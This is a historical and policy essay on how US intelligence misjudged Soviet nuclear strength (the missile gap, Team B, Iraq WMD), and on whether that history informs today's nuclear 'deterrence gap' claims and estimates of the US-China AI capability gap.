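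The agencies gave their own reasons in October 1963, in the estimate published as the U.S. Department of State's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963). They saw no Soviet attempt to match American numbers. They also thought the Soviet Union would find it very hard to pay for a large missile force along with missile defences and a space race, and that Khrushchev increasingly wanted the money for civilian programmes. They did expect a new missile, probably smaller and in concrete silos, to enter service in 1966 or 1967, but even their high figure for 1969 included only a little over 200 launchers for new types. As in 1957, they predicted the technology better than the numbers, but this time their numbers were too low.

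Khrushchev fell from power a year after that estimate. The CIA's historians write that his successors tried to end his policy of restraint, and that the estimators did not recognise how much they would sacrifice to match or exceed the American force. *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) quotes another explanation, from a 1995 Pentagon-sponsored study, that Soviet arms factories needed steady work. Either way, the 1963 forecast may have described Khrushchev's plans fairly, and nobody in Washington could have known that he would be gone within a year.

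This does not excuse the later forecasts, because by 1966 satellites were photographing the new silos. In the year to autumn 1967, the American count of Soviet launchers rose by 380. McNamara told Congress in January 1968 that the force would keep growing, but "at a considerably slower rate than in the recent past". A year later his successor, Clark Clifford, reported that the force had more than tripled in little over two years, and also predicted a slowdown. After each forecast, the Soviet Union started building several times as many launchers as expected. According to the Wilson Center, both the agencies and the Johnson administration had begun to see the estimates of Soviet nuclear forces as a problem.

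Wohlstetter argues that the errors arose because American officials assumed Soviet leaders shared their ideas about deterrence. They first assumed that the Soviet Union wanted only a couple of hundred missiles, enough to threaten American cities. When it had clearly passed that number, they assumed it wanted only to catch up, and they continued to believe this until it was ahead. This explanation fits the timing better than embarrassment does. The change of leaders probably caused the first large errors, and beliefs about Soviet aims caused them to continue.

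These years also include the clearest case of a surprise that was not followed by an overestimate. The Soviet force exceeded the forecasts several years in a row, and each new forecast was still too low. Forecasts of the medium-range missiles aimed at Europe had also stayed too low. The agencies raised their forecast to 550–650 launchers in July 1962, which was still short, and got it right only in March 1963, with about 600 launchers finished and 75 more under construction.

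In both cases analysts could count what they had missed, whereas in 1955 and 1957 they had seen a new weapon but could not tell how many the Soviets would build. Analysts who can count launchers have less reason to allow for hidden ones. That may be why these surprises did not lead to overestimates, but this explanation was fitted to the cases afterwards.

### Team B

By the mid-1970s the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, believed that the estimates had understated Soviet progress. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) reports that in August 1975 the Board's chairman, Admiral George Anderson, asked President Ford to order a rival analysis. William Colby, then Director of Central Intelligence, put the Board off, but his successor, George Bush,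 agreed in 1976.

Three outside panels received the same data as the agencies' analysts. Two studied technical questions, and the Senate committee considered their work useful. The third, which people usually mean by "Team B", studied Soviet objectives under Richard Pipes, a Harvard specialist on Russia. Its report is the CIA's *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976). Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan summarised its view that the Soviet Union intended to surpass the United States in strategic arms and was already doing so. Senator Malcolm Wallop stressed its argument that Soviet leaders had built their forces to fight, survive and win a nuclear war, so the agencies were wrong to judge those forces by American ideas of deterrence. Air Force Intelligence had made much the same argument in footnotes since 1960.

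Team B was criticizing a real failure. Wallop listed the agencies' successive judgments: the Soviet Union would not try to build as many missiles as the United States, then it would not go far beyond the American number, then it would not seek decisive superiority. Events had disproved the first two. The CIA's internal comment, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, called the charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic" but the panel's central theme "close to the mark". It agreed that the agencies put too little effort into understanding what lay behind Soviet military policy.

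But the first two errors were about numbers of launchers and did not show that the third judgment was wrong. Later evidence, however, did not support the alarm of the 1970s. The main fear was of a "window of vulnerability", a period in which accurate Soviet missiles could destroy most American ICBMs in their silos. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, found that the window never existed, because the United States had seriously overestimated what the Soviet ICBM force could do. Some intelligence projections gave the Soviet Union as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, but at its mid-1970s rate of about 500 a year, it would have added only 5,000 in ten years.

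Those were intelligence projections, so the agencies made errors too, as Team B did. But on some questions the CIA did better than its critics. Air Force Intelligence argued that the Backfire, a new medium bomber, had some ability to attack the United States. The CIA thought the aircraft was meant for targets in Europe and Asia, and Garthoff writes that the Soviet Union eventually deployed it that way.

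Team B is the clearest example of a deliberate attempt to correct an underestimate. The Senate committee concluded that the choice of members had predetermined the result. Moynihan defended the choice, writing that the panel was meant to find out why the estimates had been too low, so it made sense to pick people who had thought they were. A similar panel in 1962, he wrote, might have used analysts who had doubted the missile gap. This makes sense for diagnosing an old mistake, but such a panel is poorly suited to producing a new forecast, because its members are unlikely to notice if they overcorrect.

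It is less clear how much Team B changed the official estimates. The committee rejected a newspaper's claim that the panel had turned the 1976 estimate around "180 degrees". Senator Gary Hart thought the exercise was a political effort to force a bleaker estimate. The committee refused to say which side was right about the Soviet Union, and Wallop objected, fairly, that nobody can judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it was accurate. Team B still has admirers. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints parts of its report and argues that some of the faults the panel found persist.

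In 1998 another outside panel, under Donald Rumsfeld, concluded that several countries with young missile programmes could develop and deploy ICBMs within five years. None had one in service by 2003, but the panel's conclusion was about what those countries could do. According to the Arms Control Association article, the agencies' own 1999 estimate gave both what could happen and what was most likely, but put what could happen first. That resembles the confusion of December 1957 more than a failed prediction.

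### Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors found that Iraq's secret nuclear programme was much larger than Western intelligence had believed. In October 2002 the American agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, search teams found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

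Lord Butler, a retired head of the British civil service, led the official British review of this failure in 2004. His committee detected a tendency for overreaction to previous errors to colour the assessments. *Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002*, a chapter of the later Chilcot inquiry, also quotes his finding that British suspicions grew between 1995 and 1998, reinforced by Iraqi concealment and deception. Butler saw signs that these suspicions had led the Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes the British assessments, to estimate on an "over-cautious or worst case basis", and that this was "not always declared as such".

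The American presidential commission that reported in 2005 described how analysts, knowing that Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before 1991, assumed it was doing so again. In effect, they wanted proof that Iraq had no weapons before they would change their minds. The missile estimators of 1960 had reasoned in much the same way about the Soviet launch sites they could not find.

Butler's finding is the most direct official support for the idea of overcorrection, since his committee could read the assessments and question the people who wrote them. But if analysts had simply overcorrected for the surprise of 1991, which was nuclear, the nuclear assessments should have been the most exaggerated. In passages quoted by openDemocracy, the committee said that the British nuclear assessments had impressed it, and that those on chemical and biological weapons seemed "less complete", though it accepted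 that these weapons were a harder subject. One possible reply is that biological weapons also came as a surprise, in 1995, when Iraq admitted to a programme it had long denied.

The timing in the United States is a bigger problem for this explanation. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) argued that unclassified American assessments were fairly reasonable until 2002. Early that year the agencies still agreed that the 1991 war, the inspections and later military action had destroyed most of Iraq's weapons programmes. An error in 1991 cannot by itself explain a change eleven years later. The attacks of September 2001 and the government's preparations for war were much closer in time. But secret assessments may have been more alarming than public ones, and Butler found worst-case thinking in Britain well before 2002. The memory of 1991 probably made analysts more willing to believe in hidden weapons,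 but something more recent probably caused the sudden change.

### How much a few cases can prove

American forecasts of Soviet strength were too low before 1949, too high in the late 1950s, too low in the 1960s and too high again in the 1970s. Any series of errors will alternate like this if neighbouring errors in the same direction are grouped together, just as runs of heads and tails alternate when a coin is tossed repeatedly. The errors also concerned different things, first dates, then numbers of launchers, and later the accuracy and power of missiles.

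A better test would compare the first forecasts after a surprise with other forecasts to see whether they are too high more often. Researchers would have to list the surprises before looking at what came next. Historians usually start with a notorious overestimate and look back for a surprise, and in most decades they can find one. Forecasts that were about right after a surprise cause no scandal, and few books discuss them.

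Scoring the forecasts is also hard. In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, Smith admitted that when audiences asked for the agencies' score, his answer was "usually vague and unconvincing". Marchio's *How good is your batting average?* (2016) opens with the remark that no question to an estimator could be more legitimate, or harder to answer, than this one.

Even if every case could be scored perfectly, there would be too few to show whether overestimates tend to follow surprises. If they followed three-quarters of surprises, rather than the half expected by chance, a researcher would need about 23 independent surprises to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference by the usual 5% standard. This history has about seven. Overestimates followed four of them: the atomic bomb, the Bison, the first ICBM and, after a long delay, Iraq. The forecasts for bomb-grade uranium,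 medium-range missiles and the ICBMs of the later 1960s stayed too low. Counting Team B as a separate case would make it five out of eight, and either result is close to what chance would produce.

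## The missile gap as a warning in today's nuclear and AI debates

Writers now use the missile gap as shorthand for an exaggerated threat. Karayanis (2026) applied it to Iran in *Missile Gap, a Myth Kennedy Rode to the White House*, Tilden (2026) to nuclear weapons in *Contriving Imaginary Gaps in Nuclear Deterrence*, and Vagle (2026) to artificial intelligence in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*. An error made in 1960 cannot show that a fear in 2026 is mistaken. The comparison helps only if the new case shares the causes of the old error. Analysts then could see a new weapon but could not count it, and they relied on assumptions about Soviet intentions.

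### The "deterrence gap"

Russia and China, especially Russia, have fairly low-yield nuclear weapons for use in a regional war, and the United States has few. Some American strategists call this a "deterrence gap". They fear that an enemy might be tempted to use such a weapon, knowing that the United States could not make a comparable response.

Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, wrote to Congress in 2022 that the war in Ukraine and China's growing arsenal had convinced him that "a deterrence and assurance gap exists". In a 2025 essay with Franklin Miller and Robert Peters, he argued that adversaries almost certainly see the gap and might conclude that they could win a war by using nuclear weapons. The Strategic Posture Commission, a bipartisan group that advised Congress, recommended more American weapons of this kind in 2023, particularly for Asia and the Pacific.

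Tilden worked for about 30 years at the US Department of Energy, where he held senior posts in intelligence and in the agency that builds American warheads. He thinks the gap is imaginary. The United States could answer a small nuclear strike with conventional forces or with nuclear weapons of various yields, and since 2020 its submarines have carried a low-yield warhead. In his view, there is a gap only if a president must reply at once, from nearby, with a weapon of about the same size. He worries that officials who talk about the gap in public are leading Russia and China to believe that the president has few choices. Because the Navy does not plan to field its new nuclear cruise missile until 2034, these officials are also suggesting that the supposed weakness will last for years.

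Tilden's comparison with the missile gap is effective rhetoric, but it fits the facts less well. The missile gap was a mistake about how many missiles existed, which satellites could correct. The two sides in the present dispute largely agree about which weapons each country has, but they disagree about what leaders in Moscow and Beijing think an American president would do, which satellites can't show. Richard and his co-authors were judging foreign leaders' beliefs, but so is Tilden when he suggests that an unpredictable president deters them well enough. He also accepts that the proposed weapons might be useful. The gap alleged today is unproven, but calling it "imaginary" goes too far.

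### Silos that satellites can see

A second nuclear argument is about the size of the arsenals. Robinson (2024), in *Don't Mind the Missile Gap*, opposed calls for an American build-up but set out the facts behind them. China had nearly 500 warheads, was on pace to triple that number by 2035, and had built three new ICBM fields. The Pentagon expected the United States to face two major nuclear powers at once by the 2030s, for the first time in its history. Senator Tom Cotton said China alone would reach "nuclear overmatch" by the end of the decade. Matthew Kroenig, a member of the Posture Commission, quoted Kennedy's line that America should be "second to none". Robinson replied that Kennedy was a poor model, because he went ahead with his build-up after learning that the United States was in the lead.

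The evidence for China's build-up is far better than what American estimators had in the 1950s, when they inferred Soviet strength partly from factory floor space and Khrushchev's boasts. Even in 1960, American intelligence could not confirm a single Soviet ICBM base outside the test range. Researchers made China's new silo fields public in 2021 using commercial satellite photographs.

Some of the old uncertainty remains. A photograph of a closed silo does not show whether it holds a missile, or how many warheads the missile carries. The figure for 2035 is a forecast that assumes China will add about 90 warheads a year for eleven years, and its leaders could change their minds. But estimates could be too low as well as too high. Tilden and Robinson both chose precedents in which Americans exaggerated, but in the later 1960s American forecasts stayed too low even though satellites were photographing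 the new Soviet silos.

### Needless races

Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl made the best-developed version of the AI argument in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in July 2022. They warned against "mistaken sprints", in which a country rushes to build a weapon because it wrongly believes a rival is ahead or close behind. They borrowed the term "suboptimal" from the political scientist Charles Glaser, who uses it for a build-up that is poorly matched to the dangers a state faces.

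The paper uses the missile gap as one of its two historical cases, repeating Daniel Ellsberg's claim that the 1961 estimate counted exactly four Soviet ICBMs. It argues that the rapid American missile buildup was not needed to deter a Soviet first strike, and that it hastened the arrival of a world in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. This argument somewhat overstates the effect of the forecasts, which made the American ICBM programme faster and larger but did not start it.

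The other case is the German atomic bomb. Many of the scientists who worked on the American bomb feared that Germany would build one first. But in June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme, after his advisers told him a bomb would take three or four years. Belfield and Ruhl think better intelligence could have reduced the need for the American project, which took 0.4% of the country's economic output in 1944, and that without the project the Soviet Union would have had no secrets to steal. They accept that the scientists, given how little they knew in 1942, were right to push for it. Their article is therefore a stronger argument for investigating a rival's programme than for refusing to compete.

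Belfield and Ruhl thought AI was especially open to such mistakes because software is harder to verify than most weapons. They quoted the AI expert Missy Cummings, who argued that a country can fake AI progress fairly easily, and that other countries might then spend heavily trying to copy something that does not work. Belfield and Ruhl saw this kind of misperception in some warnings of an "AI gap" with China. They wrote that the United States and its allies still dominated the supply of computer chips, the most influential research and talent, but they warned against complacency.

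Cummings's point still holds for staged demonstrations and for military systems that outsiders never get to use, but it is much weaker for the models that have caused most of the recent alarm. Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their best models (the numbers a computer needs to run them), so anyone with enough hardware can test them. A developer can still make a model look better than it is by training it on questions like those in well-known tests, but testers can write new questions.

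### From DeepSeek to Kimi K3

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) recalled that few people had heard of the company before its success wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". In July 2026 *China's Sputnik moment* (Siskind, 2026) was still using the phrase, writing that today's Sputnik was an AI model trained in China and urging the Trump administration to act.

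Sputnik was a first, whereas R1 was surprising because a little-known Chinese company had come so close to the leading American models. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of capability, and every model at the top of it from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. R1 scored 139 on the index, and OpenAI's o3-mini, released eleven days later, scored 141, although the margins of error overlap.

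Something similar happened in July 2026, but this time an official check came quickly. Moonshot, a Beijing company, released its AI model Kimi K3 on 16 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which is building the parts of a website that users see. According to Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026), analysts were saying four days after the release that K3 could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks".

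The British and American government AI testing bodies, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had already begun a joint evaluation. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly worse than the newest American models at tasks such as turning a software flaw into a working attack. Eight days after K3's release, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. By comparison, American intelligence took four years after the first Soviet ICBM test to reach a roughly correct count of the missiles.

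The test covered only hacking, and a model can be close to the leaders at one skill and far behind at another, so the result did not prove the early reports wrong. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire contrasted Moonshot's claim to match the best American models with the government result, but still thought K3 was probably the best model with published weights.

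### How far behind are the Chinese models?

Most careful measurements express the distance as the time since an American model first performed as well. CAISI (2026) did this for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Epoch AI has also compared open models, whose weights are published, with closed ones, whose weights are kept private. The Decoder reported a similar estimate by AISI.

Other figures measure the gap as a difference in test scores. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a smaller one in October.

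| Source | Period | Comparison | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | from January 2026 | open and closed models | 4 months on average |
| The Decoder, citing AISI | before the K3 test | open and closed models | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in early 2025 |
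| *China narrows the AI gap*, citing Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | Chinese and American models | 6%, down from 9% in May |
| China Daily | October 2026 | Chinese and American models | about 3% |

The percentages make the Chinese models look much closer than the months do, partly because a percentage gap can shrink while the delay stays the same. Suppose a Chinese model always matches the American leader of seven months earlier, and the leader's odds of answering a test question correctly (right answers divided by wrong ones) rise fourfold every seven months. When the American model scores 50%, its odds are 1 and the Chinese model's are 0.25, so the Chinese model scores 20%, which is 60% lower. When the American model reaches 98%, its odds are 49 and the Chinese model's are 12.25, so the Chinese model scores about 92%, which is only about 6% lower even though it is still seven months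 behind.

The newest report suggests the opposite of China Daily's. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to as much as nine months, partly because of American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers.

Some of these sources have an interest in the result. China Daily is a state newspaper, and NIST, which houses CAISI, describes the centre as part of its effort to secure American leadership in AI. Singh, a security writer, argues in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (2026) that nobody outside the AI companies can measure who is winning, so the numbers come from people who profit from them. That claim is too broad for released models, which outside groups routinely test.

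The tests have also limited how wrong estimates of the American lead can be. An article in The Cipher Brief said that people had once assumed a lead of more than a year, and that it had shrunk to two or three months. Compared with Epoch's average of seven months, the first figure is too high and the second too low, as one would expect if the surprise of 2025 had caused an overcorrection. But these errors are a matter of months, far smaller than the errors in the missile forecasts of 1960.

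### What outsiders cannot test

Singh's criticism is stronger for unreleased models. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China runs models that are not public, so the real gap "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest". Outsiders cannot test unreleased American models either.

Computing capacity is also hard to measure. Satellites can photograph a large data centre but cannot show which chips are inside or what the chips are doing. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) judges that export controls have left China short of computing capacity, and that Chinese developers use distillation partly to get around the shortage.

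China's aims are as open to misreading as Soviet aims were. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not trying to build artificial general intelligence, a system that could do most kinds of mental work. He said they want to use AI throughout the economy, including in factories, hospitals and government. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argued in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that Washington is treating AI like the space race or the nuclear build-up, with one finish line and one winner, although the two countries are taking different paths. If they are right, Americans who assume China wants what they would want are repeating a mistake of the missile estimators. But policymakers' stated goals do not show what a secret military programme is doing, and Chan also noted China's armed forces and security agencies have long wanted to use AI.

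### Whether complacency is the greater danger

Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, thinks the United States is too relaxed. He writes that China's AI industry is approaching parity and that the American armed forces are badly unprepared for war with large numbers of AI-controlled drones. He says Chinese manufacturers will make 8 to 15 million drones in 2026, while the Pentagon plans to raise its own production to 300,000 by 2027. The difference is alarming, but the figures compare a whole industry's output with one military's purchases. The three-to-one missile ratio of 1959 had a similar fault.

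Ferguson also opposes a treaty to slow AI development, because a country could hide or falsify its software and training data, so nobody could reliably check that it was complying. This is a serious objection, but it also makes his own view of China's progress less certain, since he cannot see hidden systems any better than an inspector could.

Other writers argue that how far China trails matters less than what its models can do. *Red Lines*, a CNAS report on seven Chinese developers, finds that their systems can already contribute meaningfully to cyberattacks, and recommends that the government judge the risk in absolute terms. A speaker in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* similarly argued that even if China stays six to nine months behind, its models will eventually cross dangerous thresholds. This argument does not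 depend on exaggerating Chinese strength, so the history of the missile gap does not count against it. But it supports improving defences more than building American models faster, because a larger American lead would not make the Chinese models less capable.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture by the mid-2030s. The country ahead in AI might then be able to build enough to destroy its rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. This forecast depends on an AI lead turning quickly into weapons. According to The Cipher Brief, armed forces need years to absorb AI, so a lead of a few months means little on the battlefield.

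Paul Scharre warned in CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that believing in a race can be dangerous, because countries may cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition is real but thinks a strategy based on misunderstanding it could do more harm than the threat.

Vagle uses the missile gap to reject the argument that China would win if the United States slowed its AI development, which he says misreads Chinese capabilities. The measurements support him in that the United States is ahead. But the Soviet Union had chosen to deploy very few of its first ICBMs, while Chinese companies are only months behind and still releasing stronger models. If they kept up their pace, an American pause of three months would reduce a seven-month lead to four, and a pause of seven months would end it. The lead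 would last longer if Chinese developers depend heavily on distilling American models, because a pause would then slow them too.
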